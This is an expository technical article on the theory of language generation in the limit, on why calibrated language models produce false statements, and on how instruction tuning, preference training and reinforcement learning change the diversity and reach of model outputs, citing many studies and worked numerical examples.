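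A generator has complete breadth if, from some step onwards, it can write every unseen string of the target and nothing else. Those strings and the examples together make up the target, so the generator would have identified it, which is impossible in general. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) credits Kalavasis and colleagues with the proof that complete breadth is as hard as identification. Complete breadth remains impossible in general even when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary.

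A generator can still cover a large part of the target. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei ranked the target's strings, for example by importance, and measured what share of the first n strings the generator writes before the adversary lists them. The lower density is the share that the generator can guarantee as n grows. They first found a method with a lower density of 1/8 for every countable collection, and later one that reaches 1/2.

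No deterministic method can guarantee more than half. Even if the generator knows the target, the adversary can keep listing the highest-ranked string still available, so the two players take about half each. If the generator could write nine strings for every example, the limit would be nine tenths. The generator therefore misses half because the players take turns, not because it is cautious.

Cai and colleagues found a simpler method that also reaches one half. It uses the same chain of candidates but considers more of them only after its current choice has survived for a long time. Meanwhile, it writes the highest-ranked strings available, so the few strings it loses when a choice turns out to be wrong hardly affect the total. If the adversary must fix the order of its examples in advance, a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

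These densities count everything the generator writes during an infinite game, in which it keeps learning. A language model in use is more like the generator at a single step, with a fixed set of strings it could write. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, distinguish the two measures and report a weaker guarantee for the single-step one. For every countable collection, some generator repeatedly reaches steps at which it could write nearly the whole target. But for some collections, no generator can permanently keep its coverage above a fixed share.

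### Missing regions

A high overall share can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, describe a set containing all positive integers except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. Only 210 of the first million numbers are missing, and the share of missing numbers approaches zero, but the gaps get longer without limit. In a language, such a gap could be a topic or style that the generator almost never uses.

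They therefore measure the generator's share in every large region, wherever it lies. The general guarantee of one half fails under this measure, because for some countable collections, every generator that eventually writes only valid strings must omit almost all the strings in arbitrarily large regions.

Some strings become safe to generate only after an example has ruled out a smaller candidate. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, divide the target into layers according to which smaller candidates contain each string. The adversary can take the first string in each layer, and then the generator and adversary alternate, so the generator gets half of each layer, rounded down. If 12 strings all belong to one layer, the generator gets 6. If they form four layers of three, it gets 4, and if each string has its own layer, it gets none.

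For strings arranged along a line, they calculate the best possible guarantee for each target and prove that one generator can achieve it for all targets at once. The guarantee can take any value from zero to one half. If the strings have two or more coordinates, such as one for topic and one for tone, a single best generator may not exist, because doing as well as possible on one target can mean doing worse on another. A designer would then have to decide which targets matter more.

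These are worst-case results, and they don't establish why any particular model lacks variety. Deployed assistants can also lose variety during their later training.

### Wrong examples and occasional mistakes

The original game assumes that every example is valid, which is not true of text from the web. Mehrotra and colleagues allow the adversary to insert invalid strings and leave out valid ones. Generation remains possible for every countable collection if the share of invalid examples approaches zero, even if infinitely many examples are invalid. If the share stays at one in a hundred, generation is impossible for some collections.

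Broad coverage is harder to guarantee. If invalid examples never stop, no method can guarantee a positive density for every countable collection, however rare these examples become. A guarantee is possible if the share of invalid examples approaches zero and the examples roughly follow a fixed order, with simple strings before difficult ones. Mehrotra and colleagues compare this ordering to curriculum learning, which means training a model on easier material first.

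Strauss and colleagues instead let the generator itself make mistakes forever, as long as the share of mistakes in its output approaches zero. For example, it could write an invalid string at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, or 19 mistakes in the first million steps. Allowing such mistakes can help greatly if the adversary permanently withholds most of the target. If the examples only ever cover 2% of the target, a generator that must eventually stop making mistakes can guarantee only 1% of the target, while one allowed rare mistakes can guarantee 98%.

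This large gain depends on unlimited time. At its rare risky steps, a generator could try every possible string in turn, and it would eventually reach every string of the target that the adversary hasn't listed. But only 19 of the first million steps would be risky, so a user would hardly notice the added breadth.

### Finite data, probabilities and prompts

The theorem guarantees success after some finite number of examples but doesn't specify how many. For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number is always enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*, show how large this number can be.

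The difficulty comes from languages that overlap in a large but finite number of strings. Suppose two candidates have exactly 1,000 strings in common, and the adversary lists those first. The generator still has no safe answer, because every new string is missing from at least one candidate, so it needs at least 1,001 examples. For two languages defined by context-free grammars, no algorithm can always calculate a sufficient number of examples. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, the number can be calculated but may be enormous. For three regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each with a ten-state machine, the general upper bound is 2^1000 examples. Arenas and colleagues also prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

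The theory also leaves out probabilities. A string is either valid or invalid, and after some step the generator writes only valid ones. A real language model never rules a string out completely, so in practice it matters how often it writes an invalid one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan deliberately leave out the statistical patterns of real text to show that generation is possible without them. Real models rely on these patterns, which may be why they need far fewer examples than the theory's worst case.

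Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the game to prompts. At each step, the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string, and the generator has to complete it to a valid string that hasn't appeared yet. A generator can still succeed for every countable collection of candidate languages if each language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. It uses the same chain of candidates and searches the last one for a string that begins with the prompt. In principle, this works even if no earlier example began with that prompt.

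But the examples so far may not show how to continue a given prompt. Suppose two candidate languages both contain every string that begins with "a". The first also contains the strings of odd length that begin with "b", and the second contains those of even length. After a million examples that begin with "a", the generator can only guess how to continue the prompt "b". It will learn the answer once the adversary lists a string that begins with "b", but no fixed number of examples is enough for every order in which the adversary could list the strings.

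### When valid means true

If the target is the set of all true statements, a string is valid when it is true. The general theorem doesn't cover this case if the facts are arbitrary. Suppose there is an endless list of people, and each could have any birthday. The possible sets of true birthday statements then can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the collection isn't countable. If a generator gives a birthday for a person who hasn't appeared yet, the adversary can choose a target in which that date is wrong.

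Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often a language model can be expected to make false statements about such facts. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text.

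The estimate uses a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for predicting how often something new will turn up. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The number of facts seen only once suggests how many others the corpus just missed, so the method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would give birthdays not in the corpus.

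A calibrated model therefore gives roughly 20% of its probability to birthday statements that it hasn't seen. For each person, one possible date is right and 364 are wrong, and nothing in the corpus distinguishes them. About 19.9% of the model's birthday statements should then be false. In simplified form, the result is:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

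The corrections are small if the corpus is large and there are many more false statements than true ones. The rate is specific to one kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about what someone had for lunch. If half of these posts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements of this kind.

There is no such minimum for facts that usually appear several times, or for those that follow a rule, like sums. Titles of published articles normally appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, a well-known kind of false output. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as another possible cause.

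### Prompts, and answers like "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts and the option to decline to answer to the first version of the theorem. It also relates writing to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever its probability is above a certain threshold. In the test, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Apart from some correction terms, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate on this test.

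Models also make errors that aren't about arbitrary facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts reliably by spelling out the word. Better models can eliminate this kind of error because the answer follows a rule. But reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday if the model lacks the information. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew.

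Kalai and colleagues also explain why training should make a model calibrated in the sense they need. If the model writes the statements above the threshold more often than they occur in real text, slightly lowering all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would reduce the training loss. A well-optimized model should have no such easy improvement left. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training, which fits this explanation. But this is only indirect evidence, because choosing among four options is different from writing freely.

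### Are false statements inevitable?

A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the theorem can't apply to every possible model. Kalai and colleagues agree and describe a more useful exception, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else. This system isn't calibrated to ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and later training can reduce them by making the model somewhat less calibrated.

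Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, they prove that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, also give some to false ones. The minimum rate of false statements in their proof depends on how much probability the model gives to unseen statements. It doesn't shrink as the corpus grows, so more data alone would not solve the problem for a model that keeps writing new statements at the same rate.

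Both proofs assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums, where a learned rule separates true statements from false ones, so the calculator can produce a correct sum that nobody has written before without contradicting the proofs. The assumption is also wrong for much of what a model can infer from general patterns. The results therefore show only that new statements are usually false when the model has no way to tell which ones are true.

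"Truth" also has a narrow meaning in this setting. Das and Srivastava point out that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. By this definition, a true statement that the source could never produce is a hallucination. If the source mixes fact and fiction, an invented plot could count as a fact. "Borges and AI" makes a similar point, that a language model continues a text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true.

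Kalai and Vempala say their result doesn't depend on models writing one word at a time. Because of the chain rule, it would also hold for a model that produced complete documents at once. Writing word by word may still cause additional mistakes in practice, since a model can start a sentence that has no true ending. The result doesn't depend on errors in the training text either, because the proofs assume there are none.

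The minimum rate applies to statements or questions distributed as in the training text, so it doesn't predict how often users will get a false answer. Users may ask mostly about famous people, whose birthdays appear many times in that text. The minimum also doesn't apply in the same way when the facts are in the prompt. If a user asks for a summary of a supplied document, the system can check each claim against the document, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why false claims must remain.

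If later training can reduce false statements, why do they persist in finished assistants? Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test the assistants. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than that answer. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour those that guess.

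They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 9. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. To benefit, a model must estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right, but GPT-4's estimates on multiple-choice questions became less accurate after reinforcement learning.

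## How does training a model as an assistant change the space?

A base model continues a prompt with likely text, which may not help the person who wrote the prompt. Developers therefore keep training the model after it has learned to predict text. This post-training changes the probabilities of the continuations, so the same prompt selects a different region of the space.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue ordinary next-token training on them. Preference training comes next. People or other models compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, many developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a program checks them, and training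 makes the successful ones more probable.

### One question, two models

Suppose someone gives the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" to a base model and to an assistant. The base model might continue with "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth? How do I clean a wool rug?", because questions on the web often appear in lists. The assistant might continue with "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then apply cold water." Both models could write either continuation, but with different probabilities.

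In the mixture formula, the question fits several sources, including lists of questions and forum posts whose writers go on to describe their carpets. Instruction tuning shifts most of the weight to texts in which someone answers the question. Chat programs also put markers around the user's message, and these markers are further evidence that an answer comes next.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the base model already contains much of the assistant's behavior. They had the base model Llama 3 70B write answers, with a much smaller assistant supplying one word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor (its effective number of choices per token) then fell to a level typical of assistants. They conclude that post-training mainly makes openings such as "Sure"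 likely, and that the base model already had predictable continuations for them. But the small assistant stepped in wherever the base model was uncertain, so its words may have influenced more than the tone of the answers.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

In the usual form of preference training, a second network learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score, called the reward. Training then raises the average reward while keeping the new probabilities close to the old ones. It does this by subtracting a penalty, which is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities multiplied by a constant β. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the solution to this problem, which in words is:

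new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers to the prompt, so the new probabilities add up to one. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the probabilities change a lot.

For the question about the carpet, suppose there are only three continuations, with invented rewards.

| Continuation | Old probability | Reward | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 0.1 | New, β = 0.05 |
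|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 60% | 0 | 21% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| A short answer | 30% | 0.8 | 53% | 29% | 5% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 10% | 1.0 | 26% | 71% | 95% |

With β at 0.05, the numerator is 0.1 × e^20, or about 49 million, for the instructions, 2.7 million for the short answer and 0.6 for more questions. The reward for the instructions is only 0.2 higher than for the short answer, but this multiplies the odds of the instructions against the short answer by e^4, or about 55. The short answer was three times as likely as the instructions before training, but afterwards the instructions are 18 times as likely as the short answer. The effective number of continuations falls from about 2.5 to 1.2, even though the short answer was nearly as good.

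The formula describes the ideal result, which real training only approximates. The formula never reduces a string's probability to zero, because both factors in the numerator are positive. Post-training therefore leaves the same strings in the space, but makes some so improbable that sampling almost never produces them.

### Raters and familiar wording

The reward can favour answers that were already common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They represent this by adding α times the logarithm of the old probability to the reward. The formula then becomes:

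new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the exponent affects their relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is three times β, the first joke rises to 87%. The training thus sharpens the distribution over complete texts, which Karan and Du tried to do through sampling.

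To test for this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so raters may have preferred the more probable answer because it was better written. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

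### Fewer plausible next steps

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training. They drew 50 outputs per prompt for tasks such as writing stories and news. The branching factor was usually two to five times lower after post-training, and at the start of an answer it could drop from 12 to 1.2.

In one series of models tested on story writing, the effective number of choices per token fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with instruction tuning and to 2.17 with preference training. Over 100 tokens, the drop from 4.05 to 2.17 reduces the effective number of continuations by a factor of about 10^27. More than 10^33 remain, although many of them may tell much the same story.

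A base model and the assistant trained from it can also have similar branching factors. On science and technology questions, at a lower temperature and with five worked examples in the prompt, the branching factor of Llama 3 70B was 1.31 before post-training and 1.28 after. The examples probably already established the answer format, so post-training had less to add.

The stage that reduces variety most can differ between models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor by 42% and preference training by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 15% and 26%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares three versions of the newer Olmo 3 and attributes much of the difference to the training data. Variety fell most sharply during instruction tuning when the example answers came from only two other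 models, and during preference training when the examples were more varied.

Some of this loss of variety is desirable. If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum, at least nine are wrong, and a model that always gives the right answer has less variety. In the Olmo 3 study, nearly all of the narrowing on some tasks came from removing errors, while on others most of it came from a loss of variety among correct answers.

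### Similar answers from different assistants

If each assistant had its own narrow style, users could still get variety by asking several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. In their main comparison, 25 models each answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers measured how similar the answers were with an embedding model, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

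A model's own answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request pairs. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on text written by other models as possible reasons, so post-training may not be the only cause.

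For comparison, random pairs of answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of these pairs answer different requests, so they would differ whether or not the models were original. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers that express different ideas but respond to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat some ideas, but part of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

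Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. The original paper describes two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, one image dominated and many others were less common. A river appeared in 81% of answers, a sculptor in 18%, a pickpocket in 16% and a weaver in 14%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much more alike the models' answers are than those of 50 people.

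### How far a prompt restores variety

An assistant that writes the same kind of joke every time may still be able to write others. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Even if the model always gives the most probable answer, that answer is now a list, and a probable list contains several different jokes.

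On poems, stories and jokes, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from separate requests for one answer each, as measured with an embedding model. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
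| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, while for stories it came from adding the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding the probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

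Zhang and colleagues also followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its training. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 21% after instruction tuning and 11% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%. This is good evidence that preference training made many alternatives unlikely after an ordinary request without removing them from the model. Asking for several answers is an easy first step for users who want unusual results, though smaller models sometimes wrote worse texts this way.

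### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes a model more likely to write solutions that the base model could already write, or also lets it write solutions that the base model could not.

Taken literally, the second option is impossible, because the base model already gives a positive probability to every string that fits in its context window. "Could write" therefore has to mean that the model produces a correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

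Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the chance of solving each in one attempt as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

The trained model succeeds more than five times as often on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model has a 2.5% chance of solving B. The two models' curves therefore cross between 1 and 256 attempts.

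*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

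With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, there were 25 problems that the base model solved only rarely, and for 24 of these at least one of its solutions was valid. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

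Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model stayed ahead of its base model even when both were given many attempts, presumably because the stronger model's solutions contained methods that the base model would almost never have used.

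### Replies to the many-attempts test

In reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model for up to 1,024 attempts. This suggests that some of the base models' success comes from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, although Yue and colleagues found few of these in their small sample.

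Another reply, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), is that making familiar steps more reliable can bring within reach complete solutions that are, in practice, new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. The whole solution then succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 95% per step, the solution succeeds more than once in three attempts.

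How well models combine familiar steps depends on the task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target number. After reinforcement learning, models also solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that were absent from training. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, training improved separate mathematical skills but did not reliably improve performance on problems that combine them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

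*KARL* (2026) reports gains on tasks in which a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions. The trained model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in 16. This is a large gain, but the base model could still overtake the trained model if both were given more attempts, because base models in the mathematics tests often needed far more than 16 to catch up.

### What the crossings look like up close

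A crossing can also happen by chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one from a small experiment in which the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested nine published models for statistically reliable crossings, where the trained model clearly leads its base model at a small number of attempts and clearly trails it at a larger one. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models. The length limit had a large effect. One base model hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version, and unfinished attempts normally count as failures.

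On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed reliable crossings, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss within 128 attempts. In another experiment, with a small model and 3,000 problems, all four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

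The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, training helped with hard problems, but for 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. In most of these cases, it still failed when the researchers started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

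*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found changes in both directions. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, it stopped solving a growing number of others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) had found more losses than gains. A model's overall pass@k score can therefore stay level or fall while it learns to solve problems it could not solve before. However, if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the apparent gains may be solutions it would have found with more attempts.

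### How rare a solution can be

The formula for preference training doesn't require a good answer to be common at first. With β at 0.05 and a reward of 1, the formula multiplies the numerator by almost 500 million. But reinforcement learning finds high-reward answers by sampling from the model, so it can only reward answers that the model produces.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models trained from scratch on 9 million simple text games. In one game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often players in the training games switched to the hammer in time.

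When switching was common in the games, reinforcement learning made the models switch more reliably. When it occurred in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the hammer became even less likely. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. The method compares groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn to switch from a group only if it switches and wins in at least one of those attempts. A run had a 50% chance of success when about 35 such groups were expected from the base model's probabilities.

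More informative rewards can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model was trained to produce a target string that it initially wrote in about 0.5% of attempts. Training failed when only a perfect match earned a reward, but with partial credit for similar strings, the model succeeded in nearly 50% of attempts. By the pass@256 standard, the base model could already produce the string, since a 0.5% success rate gives a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, although the paper presents the result as learning beyond what the base model could do.

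Rewards also do more than make the model's already probable answers more probable, which is called sharpening. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewarding correct answers, using mathematics problems and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Sharpening brought limited gains, while rewarding correct answers worked much better. Sharpening reinforces the most probable answer even when it is wrong, whereas a reward for correctness can favour a less common solution.

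A model can apply what it learns from successful attempts to cases in which it had none. In 138 of the game experiment's 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. During one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to try another tool when the usual one fails.
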